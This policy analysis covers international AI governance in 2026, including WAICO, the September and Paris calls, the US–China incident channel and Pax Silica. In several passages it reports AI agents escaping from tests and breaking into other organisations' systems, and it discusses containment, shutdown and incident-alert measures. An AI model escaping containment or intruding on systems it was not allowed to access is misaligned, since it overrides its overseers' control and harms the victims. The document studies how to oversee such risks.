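Guterres publicly supported WAICO. According to Xinhua, he called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His presence gave the founders some legitimacy but did not make WAICO part of the UN. Two months later he also welcomed the Finnish–Norwegian call for a new institution, so his support for WAICO shows that he favours wide participation in general, not that he prefers the Chinese design.

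China Economic Review describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. The criticism is fair, because the Chinese government tells others to respect the UN. The General Assembly can't review WAICO's spending or choose its leaders. Small foreign ministries also now have to follow meetings in Shanghai as well as Geneva and New York. If China and its partners make their agreements in Shanghai and only give speeches at the UN, the Dialogue will become less useful.

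According to Klerk, the founders reply that WAICO treats the UN as the central platform. Intergovernmental organisations outside the UN are also common, but the case for this one would be stronger if it used its freedom to provide things the UN bodies cannot afford, such as training and shared computing power, rather than to hold another annual debate about principles.

### Could WAICO work with the Western-led institutes?

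The easiest way for WAICO to cooperate would be to teach from the Network's published guide to automated testing and use the free British and Singaporean software in its courses. This would require no agreement or permission, and WAICO's members would learn to evaluate AI systems as well as use them.

Joint work on languages would be almost as safe and would help both sides. For example, the Network's automated markers did poorly in Kiswahili, a national language of Tanzania, which is a WAICO member. Other members could supply speakers of Russian, Portuguese, Indonesian or Amharic, which the Network's language and agent exercises did not cover. The institutes could run such tests on open-weight models, as they mostly have so far.

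Testing unreleased models together is unrealistic. The companies would have to trust an organisation in Shanghai with information about their newest products, and the US government recently hesitated to let even Britain see them first. Western sanctions against Russia, Belarus and Iran would also complicate technology transfer. Washington wants the Network to counter authoritarian influence, so it would probably oppose a formal link with a body that China founded.

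WAICO also has no obvious counterpart for a national institute that wants to compare results. The institute would need a laboratory or at least a technical team to work with, and WAICO's founders have announced neither. Until they do, contacts between individual members of WAICO and the Network are more likely to work than a link between the two organisations. Singapore would be a natural choice from the Network, since it has led the Network's language tests and its national AI programme builds on a Chinese model. Indonesia or Brazil could be its counterpart from WAICO, because both have reasons to stay on good terms with Washington as well as Beijing.

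## The Finnish–Norwegian call and the Paris call

Neither WAICO nor the UN's new bodies test frontier models. In autumn 2026, middle powers (states with diplomatic or economic weight that do not lead in frontier AI) tried to narrow this gap with two short texts. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, with Norway and Finland listed first. It raises the idea of a new international institution. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Fewer states signed it, but ten companies also signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither text is legally binding.

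### What moved the middle powers

Over the summer, AI agents repeatedly escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. The September call refers to these incidents, and to warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace efforts to manage the risks.

Another motive was access to the most advanced models. When G7 leaders met in Évian in June, the American government had just cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. President Emmanuel Macron of France said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such models but criticised the order as nationalist, SecurityWeek reported. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that America and Europe both gain if Europeans can safely use the best models (The National, 2026). The dispute also added to European distrust of American dominance in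 AI (Newsday, 2026).

These two motives can conflict, because governments that fear dangerous models want fewer people to have them, while those that fear being cut off want guaranteed access. The September call addresses both with a request for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

Some leaders also wanted a role in regulating AI. The day before the call came out, Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada urged the United States, China and France to work with his country on regulation and described all four as at the forefront of AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. That description somewhat overstates the positions of Canada and France. Carney had also talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. But *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of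 AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that when reporters asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, his AI minister pointed to domestic legislation and to $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

### What the September call asks for

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is a few hundred words long and makes three demands, each addressed to a different group.

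The call says companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and that qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks. The word "mandatory" is puzzling because the call addresses this demand to companies and does not ask any parliament to pass a law. A company could claim to comply by making tests compulsory under its own rules, which it can change. Still, the demand goes beyond current practice in most countries, where an institute gets access to a model only if the company agrees.

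Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure countries in every region have scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. The signatories could start on this part without anyone else's consent. The European Commission, for instance, receives incident reports under the AI Act and could agree on a way to share the non-confidential ones.

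UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" with three tasks:

- It would set standards. The Network's guide to automated testing does not cover which results are too dangerous to accept.
- It would enable verification. The verb "enable" leaves open whether the institution would inspect companies itself or arrange access for national institutes.
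- It would convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

GPT-6 Astra shows what the third task might involve. OpenAI began releasing the model two days after announcing that it had reached the company's highest cyber risk level. If the institution had existed and used the same threshold, governments would have had two days to meet. They could have compared test results and warned operators of vulnerable networks, but the call gives the institution no power to delay a release. A useful threshold would therefore have to trigger a meeting well before the launch, so someone would have to test the model early and report the result.

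The call does not specify the institution's membership, budget or voting rule, or whether its model should be the nuclear agency or some other body. It also uses the weak verb "explore" and sets no deadline for exploring. But it lists specific tasks and addresses all UN members, which none of the summit declarations did for a new safety institution.

### Twenty states and the European Commission

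The list published on 21 September has 22 names, representing 20 states and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and von der Leyen signed for the Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 21 countries, perhaps by counting Finland twice.

| Region | States |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain |
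| Asia and the Middle East | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| North America and Oceania | Australia, Canada |

France and Britain are not signatories to the September call, although both took part in the Paris meeting in November and the Paris text cites the call with approval. The United States, China, Japan and India are not signatories either. The call remains open for endorsement, but no later signatories are known.

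More than half of the states are European and none is Latin American, so the group is not yet inclusive in the sense used here. It does include members of different existing bodies. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission belong to the Network, and Kazakhstan was a founder of WAICO. Companies based in Canada and the United Arab Emirates signed the safety pledge of May 2024, so not all the states in the group are just customers for AI.

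On 22 September, a day after the call came out, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

### The scientists' letter of 13 October

Three weeks after the call, about 400 scientists from 34 countries proposed an international body with a narrower purpose. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the body's two main tasks would be to set standards for containment (keeping an AI system inside the environment where its developers run it) and to maintain a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public.

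In the letter, the scientists called for developers to keep models with advanced cyber abilities air-gapped at first, with no connection to outside networks, and under independent oversight. They said organisations that develop or test these models should adopt strict containment standards immediately, while governments work on a formal regime. Two weeks after six American companies had signed the voluntary White House accord, the scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough.

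This proposal is easier to put into practice than the September call. An inspector can check whether a computer has a network connection, whereas experts may disagree for months about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The letter also responds directly to what went wrong in the summer. But a contained model can still help a user plan a biological attack once the company releases it, and the UN panel has warned that agents may learn to plan around stronger security.

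Air-gapping would also make outside testing harder, because national institutes could no longer reach a model over the internet. They would have to work on the company's premises or run the model in a secure laboratory of their own. That would be easier for AISI, which has the staff, than for a small institute in a country without an AI company.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said four days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the September call, in which the president of her own Commission asked UN members to explore a new institution. It is also too broad, because an agent can do damage during a test in California before its developer has put it on the European market.

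### What companies and governments promised in Paris

The Paris call grew out of the conversations in Évian, where Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked for an "international forum" in which countries could draw up rules. Macron brought together about 50 people on 9 November, many of them by video. They included eight other national leaders, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, executives from seven companies, and representatives of the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The article does not mention any EU officials.

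The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) announces a framework for cooperation with three commitments. Under the first, governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The call gives the Network a role in making methods and results comparable and available to more countries.

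The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. According to the full text published by the Government of the Netherlands, the repository could include benchmarking tools, risk assessments, stress test results, and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This may be the most useful promise in either call for a country without an institute, which could compare several models in one place and repeat some of the tests. But the text does not specify a host, a starting date, or who decides which findings are sensitive. If each company decides for itself, the repository may contain mostly favourable results.

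In the second commitment, on responsibility, all signatories agree to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, and to independent evaluation by third parties. The more specific paragraph on developers is weaker. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic could sign this without giving any new institute access to a model. It also allows arrangements in which the US government tests a model before anyone else.

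The developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down any model within their control, including during training and internal use. This goes beyond the usual safety pledges, which concentrate on release. The addition matters because the incidents of 2026 showed that a model can cause harm before the public has access to it. But a company cannot shut down copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. For such models, the developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users may remove safeguards, and add that open development has benefits worth preserving.

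Under the third commitment, governments, researchers and developers will work on rapid alerts for incidents and a common way of classifying them. The reports would cover serious cyber incidents, failures to control a model, and early signs of serious harm. They could pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments. Including early signs is sensible because a near miss at one company may reveal a fault that others share. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise the need for laws on liability for large-scale damage, including across borders. The signatories commit only to exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help.

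| | September call | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluators | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | Shared reporting | Common classification and rapid alerts |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Companies must be able to stop models they control |
| Test results | Not mentioned | Public repository of non-sensitive findings |
| New body | UN members should explore an institution | Signatories will explore a mechanism for incidents |
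| Capability thresholds | Mentioned but not defined | Not mentioned |
| Penalties | None | None |

The published versions differ on one important word, "verification". In the French and Dutch copies, the participants want "tangible and immediate results" in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The copy in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out verification, possibly because of a late change to the draft. The difference has little practical effect, since even the longer version mentions verification only in its introduction, not in any of the three commitments.

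### Six signatories or nine

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris call, according to the Canadian list. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the same six countries a day later. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also includes Japan among the first supporters.

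The nine countries on the Dutch list are exactly those whose leaders took part in the meeting. The three governments missing from Canada's list may have signed after Canada compiled it, or Dutch officials may have treated everyone present as a signatory. Japan's signature is in some doubt because its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. She preferred to talk about technical exchanges and the expertise of Japan's institute. Six signatures are therefore certain, and the other three are probable at best.

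The companies on the Canadian list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list has the same names except Sakana AI. Four research and civil society groups also signed, including LawZero, Bengio's safety organisation. Google and Meta did not sign, although they had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both documents.

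Bessent took part in the discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed. Only five states signed both the September call and the Paris call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Fifteen of the September signatories, among them Germany, Australia, Singapore and both African states, are not on the Paris lists. Some may not have been invited, since the meeting was small, and the call remains open. So far France has mostly signed up companies rather than the states that wanted an institution.

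### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain did not join the September call, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. At the Paris meeting, he repeated that AI would be at the forefront of that presidency and offered AISI's expertise, according to Libnanews (2026). The British government wants to advance international standards and encourage uses of AI such as cancer and dementia research.

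The G20 brings together the largest economies, including the United States and China, the two governments that matter most to frontier AI. Neither joined either call. India, Russia, the EU and the African Union are also members, as are five signatories of the September call: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. Finland and the Netherlands are represented only through the EU, and Norway and Singapore would need an invitation from the host to take part.

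G20 leaders decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block any text. The group has no permanent staff to run tests or keep a registry. Its leaders are therefore unlikely to agree to create a strong institution. It would be more realistic for them to agree on a common definition of a serious incident and a list of officials to call when one occurs, because this would not limit any government's companies.

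Britain is well placed to prepare it, because AISI knows the models and the methods better than almost any other public body. But AISI had only just regained early access to American models when Burnham spoke in Paris, and Britain might put that access at risk if it pressed Washington hard on binding rules. This may be one reason Britain did not sign the September call, though the government may also have wanted to look neutral before its presidency.

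### Objections to the calls

Critics' main complaint about the Paris call is that nobody can enforce it. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, made this criticism. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for technology law at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow up.

Defenders can cite the promise of strict compliance with national standards, which would let a government give the text legal force at home. This works in the EU, where the AI Office can already fine companies. It does little in Canada, which relies largely on voluntary agreements and whose AI minister could cite only proposed regulations on chatbots, so Martin-Bariteau is right about Canada. Publicity is weaker than enforcement, but it could have some effect. If OpenAI puts its test results in the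 repository and Microsoft does not, journalists and large customers will notice. However, there is no deadline for creating the repository.

The lack of thresholds is more serious for the September call, because one of the institution's three tasks depends on them. Governments never agreed on the shared thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. The Paris call does not address thresholds. In this respect it is weaker than the companies' 2024 pledge, which required each signatory to set its own limits.

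It is reasonable to let the institution set the exact thresholds after it has been founded, since 20 heads of government are not the right people to decide how much help with a virus is too much. But the signatories could have chosen the kinds of ability that should trigger a meeting, such as unaided attacks on well-defended networks or substantial help with a biological weapon. They could also have started with the companies' own thresholds, as OpenAI's announcement about Astra suggests, and corrected those that proved too lenient. Without either, the institution would start with a question that governments have already failed to settle once.

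A third complaint is that governments are asking for new commitments while leaving existing law unused. Eight of the September signatories and three of the six in Paris are EU members, yet neither call mentions the AI Act, the one law that can compel the companies involved. The Paris call does cite the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, the Seoul commitments and the Security Council meeting.

Leaving it out may have been tactical. American companies were more likely to sign a text that did not endorse European regulation, and Norway, Canada and Bahrain are not EU members. The two approaches could also support each other, for example if the AI Office used the common incident classification when enforcing the Act. But the complaint is convincing for the EU's own governments, which can ask the AI Office to use its powers now, without a new institution or an American signature.

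BetaKit asks how effective the commitments can be without the United States and China, which lead in AI. The calls partly address this problem because leading American developers can make promises that their government will not, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Paris. If the two companies report incidents to the signatories, those governments will learn more than they do now. Yet neither company can ignore an order from Washington, as the events of June showed, and no Chinese developer signed. The calls can therefore improve what governments know about frontier AI, but they can hardly limit what the United States and China allow their companies to build.

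### How much leverage middle powers have

Middle powers have more influence over the companies than over the US and Chinese governments. Their main source of influence is their market. The September signatories include the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act for the whole EU. If all the signatories required the same independent test before a model went on sale, a company would have a strong commercial reason to submit to it. That pressure is weaker when buyers badly need the product, because a government that blocks an untested model also denies it to its own hospitals and cyber defenders. A company can also keep using the model internally without any foreign customers.

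The middle powers can also offer companies a single set of tests, which a developer would prefer to twenty. The Paris text twice promises more predictable rules and legal certainty. Altman's request for an international forum suggests that at least some companies want this. The middle powers can use this offer to bargain without threats, if they first agree with one another.

Some researchers think that these countries should reduce their dependence by building advanced AI together. In November 2025 the Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a blueprint by Bengio, CeSIA and universities in Britain, Germany and Sweden, among others. It calls on states to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent to preserve their sovereignty and security. Canada has started on its own by investing $1.6 billion in Cohere. A joint model would give its owners an alternative when the US government cuts off access,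 but it would take years to build and might never catch up with the leading models. It could also work against the purpose of the calls by adding another frontier developer that someone has to monitor.

The Netherlands has a more forceful option because ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips. In theory, the Dutch government could make sales of these machines depend on safety commitments. Neither call mentions chips, however, and the government would have a lot to lose in a trade dispute with the United States or China.

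After the 2025 Paris summit failed to unite the two leading powers, RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* argued that a narrower approach focused on security might be more practical, and that other states could help build consensus. Several signatories with ties to both powers, such as Singapore and Kazakhstan, are suited to this. They could propose an incident format that both powers might use without joining the same organisation.

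All of this would require the middle powers to act as a group. A company has to take a common demand from 20 states and the EU seriously, but it can negotiate separately with five states. Germany and the European Commission supply much of the market power behind the September call, but neither has signed the text that the companies agreed to.

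## The US–China dialogue and the US-led Pax Silica group

Neither the United States nor China signed the September call or the Paris call, but in September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. They have published very little about how either will work. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of partners that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI. It covers chips, energy and logistics rather than the safety of models.

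### The talks that lapsed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the US wanted a specialised channel for managing risks, while China treated the talks as one pillar of a stable relationship, much like earlier talks on climate.

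In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before the new dialogue. It was probably easy to reach, since neither government had shown any wish to let a machine make that decision. It does not settle the harder question of how far AI may shape the warnings and advice a president receives in the minutes before he decides.

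The Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington, and the Asia Society mainly blames its staffing. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks.

### The September agreement

Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026. Both governments feared that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who later led the talks for the United States, sounded less cooperative that month. He doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead in the technology, and he wanted to write American best practices and "roll those out to the world",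 according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

On 20 September Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The talks left out American export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). This probably helped, because the two sides could discuss runaway agents without first settling their worst technology dispute. Xi arrived for a state visit three days later, and both governments announced an agreement when the visit ended. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical except for the names and one date.

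| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and continued to write "AI". The difference matters because researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, and under that definition an "SI incident" could not yet happen. Neither government seems to intend that meaning, but they still need to agree on what counts as an incident,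 and they have not yet agreed on what to call the technology.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) also lists a memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries want to conclude as soon as possible. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and the announcement does not link it to AI.

The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng leads it for China and Bessent for the United States, and China's commerce ministry counts their September meeting as its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The dialogue therefore has two senior officials who meet often, which the Geneva talks lacked. But the AI talks could collapse if the trade truce does, and the truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A finance ministry and a vice premier's office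 are also not obvious places to take an urgent call about a malfunctioning model.

The agreement on the channel was also less complete than the announcements suggested. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Bessent still "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it, though he may have meant the detailed procedure. In the same interview, Bessent suggested that China had underestimated its own open-source models until one, Kimi, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This is an American official's guess about Chinese thinking, but it would explain why Beijing became more interested.

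### What came out of Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides next to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but he warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

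An exchange of testing practices would be new between the two governments, but it may not reveal much. Bessent mentioned practices but did not mention models or results. Chinese testers would learn most from what the Network's published guide omits, such as how to test agents or attack a model's safeguards. American officials would hesitate to share this information because attackers could also use methods for breaking safeguards.

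Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

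On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese sentence about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but does not mention the military.

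Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. The first would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained which version it accepts or how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then approve each strike without really making the decision, and both governments could still claim to have kept the agreement.

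The same day, Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us", but he gave no details or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The promise is notable because Trump had long argued that regulation would help China win the AI race.

It is unclear whether the dialogue's promised November session took place as a separate meeting. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention one. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

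### How an incident channel would work

If AI agents escaped from a test at an American company and broke into a Chinese bank, the bank's engineers would see an attack from the United States and be unable to tell whether an intelligence agency had ordered it. The Center for International Security and Strategy, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that such incidents could easily look like intentional escalation. A communication channel between the two governments would let the United States explain what had happened before China retaliated.

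The company first has to notice the escape and tell its own government. Officials then have to decide whether the case is serious enough to report, and a designated office has to contact its counterpart. A useful first message would include when the incident began, which kinds of systems the agents are attacking and whether the developer has regained control. The receiving office would confirm the message, warn likely victims and ask for what it needs to stop the damage.

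The governments have published very little of this procedure.

| Question | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Who notifies whom? | The two governments alert each other | The offices responsible, and whether companies can use the channel |
| Of what? | "Serious incidents" | The definition, and whether near misses count |
| How fast? | Nothing | Any deadline, and whether someone is on duty at night |
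| With what duty to act? | Nothing | Any duty to answer, share evidence or stop a system |

The original American proposal covered AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Bessent and He also discussed uncontrolled agents and non-state groups that use AI for cyber or biological attacks. These examples of risks do not set a threshold. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

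Some older agreements have more precise rules. Under a convention that states adopted after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, a country where a nuclear accident occurs must promptly notify any other country the accident may affect and give its time, place and nature. The United States and China are both parties. A similar rule for AI would be harder to write because an escaped AI agent may look like an ordinary hacker for days, whereas radiation is easy to measure.

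A duty to answer calls would matter as much as a duty to notify. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the phone line was working.

Even a prompt and detailed warning might not convince the other side, because a government that had ordered a cyberattack could falsely report a runaway agent. The agents' logs would be the best evidence of an accident, but a rival could also learn from them what the model can do and how its developer runs it. The two governments might share a short technical summary at first, and the logs only if the damage were severe.

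A channel between governments is least suited to open-weight models, which worry Bessent in particular because anyone can use them without guardrails. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it against an American hospital, the Chinese government may not know about the attack and so have nothing to report. The channel works best when a developer still controls the model and can tell officials what went wrong.

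### Pax Silica

On 15 November 2026, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine partners it trusts more than China. Six of the ten signatories belong to the Network of national institutes: Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other four are India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten want to protect the technologies and infrastructure that advanced AI depends on, from energy and transport to digital platforms, and to avoid relying too heavily on any one supplier.

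A News reports that the signatories will set up working groups on innovation policies, AI adoption, supply chain cooperation and security. A US official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later. The published summaries do not mention model testing, capability thresholds or safety incidents. The security group could in principle deal with model theft, which matters for safety because the developer would not supervise a stolen model, but the stated subject is the supply chain.

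Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this declaration and the September call for a new oversight institution. Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission would also have signed both if they join as expected. The two texts are compatible, since a country can want both a reliable supply of chips and testing of the models that run on them.

These states also have the same reason to sign both. They depend on American technology, which Washington can withdraw at short notice, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. The Pax Silica declaration offers them a place among the partners Washington is least likely to cut off, and signing only the September call might look unfriendly to their main supplier. But if they signed only the declaration, they would have to trust that supplier completely. The call offers them some influence over models they will use whether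 or not they helped to write the rules.

But members' dependence on the United States may weaken their voice on oversight. The United Arab Emirates needs American permission to buy the most advanced American chips, so it has to consider how hard it can press for an institution that Trump rejects. Membership also guarantees little. KJZZ reported that on 20 November, five days after the signing, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he means it, partners that joined in the hope of American investment will get less than they hoped for.

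### A first step or a substitute

Optimists about the US–China dialogue can cite the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow as a precedent for a two-country agreement followed by a wider one. The two governments agreed on the hotline in June 1963. Less than two months later, they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground, and more than 100 other states then joined. Most frontier models come from American or Chinese companies, so a wider forum without the US and Chinese governments would cover few of them. If these two governments agree on what counts as an AI incident and how to report it, other countries can adopt the same format without negotiating their own.

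A narrow start may also be the only realistic one. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends specific tasks such as technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and incident communication. Each of these could later include more countries. The Chinese government also presents the dialogue as a beginning. Its foreign ministry called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wants the United Nations at the centre, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

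The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks, however. Negotiators had worked on a test ban for years before the hotline existed. Countries could also detect many nuclear explosions from a distance, but no instrument can detect a dangerous AI model on a server in another country.

American policy is one reason to call the channel a substitute for a wider forum. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The channel also gives each power warnings from the country whose AI accidents it fears most, which is much of what it most needs from a wider forum. Both then have less reason to accept outside scrutiny in exchange for information from states that build no frontier models. They can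 also tell critics that they are already managing the risk.

For now the second view fits the facts better. The two governments disagree about where the dialogue should lead, and American resistance is enough to keep it bilateral because widening it requires both to agree. Even a closed channel still protects people in other countries, since an accident that the United States and China mistake for an attack would endanger everyone.

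The United States and China could make their dialogue more useful to other countries without creating a global authority. They could publish their definition of an incident and the format of a warning, and promise to alert any third country whose systems are at risk. So far neither government has promised, for example, to tell Indonesia if AI agents that broke into a bank in Shanghai might also be inside one in Jakarta.

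## How an inclusive body could absorb or work beside existing arrangements

The United States and China can keep their dialogue to themselves, but other states could found an inclusive body without them. If the institution proposed in September 2026 ever opened, national institutes would already have staff, testing methods and, in a few cases, agreements with the leading companies. The founders would have four broad options:

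- Absorption, in which the new body takes over the institutes' staff and functions.
- Central standards, in which the body writes the rules for testing and checks that states follow them, while the institutes continue to test.
- Mutual recognition, in which institutes accept each other's results and the body does little more than keep a list of those that qualify.
- Loose coexistence, in which every organisation carries on separately and shares what it likes.

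| | Absorption | Central standards | Mutual recognition | Loose coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The international body | National institutes, under common rules | One institute per model, and the others accept its result | Any institute that a company lets in |
| Who sees secret results? | The body's own testers | The institute that ran the test, while the body gets a summary | The institute that ran the test, while the others get a certificate | The institute that ran the test and anyone it chooses to tell |
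| Who pays? | All members, through dues | Each state for its institute, and all members for a small secretariat | Each state for its own institute | Each state for its own institute |
| What becomes of company agreements? | The body needs new ones | They continue, with a common annex | They continue, with a clause on sharing results | Nothing changes |

Founders could mix these designs, for example by having the new body absorb the work on incident reports while testing stays where it is. Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a collection of case studies by outside experts, recommends asking which functions AI governance needs rather than which existing institution it should resemble. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the answer, but the advice is sound, because most of the precedents below fit one function well and the others badly.

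### What the OECD took over from the Global Partnership on AI

One AI body, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), has already gone through a merger. Canada and France wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, an AI counterpart to the UN's climate panel, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). GPAI started in 2020 with 15 founding members and soon ran into trouble. Centres in Montreal and Paris organised all the substantive work, so the other members felt that two countries were in control. Those members also found it hard to contribute money, because governments can rarely pay into another government's research centre. The experts expected to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European governments wanted only practical tools from them.

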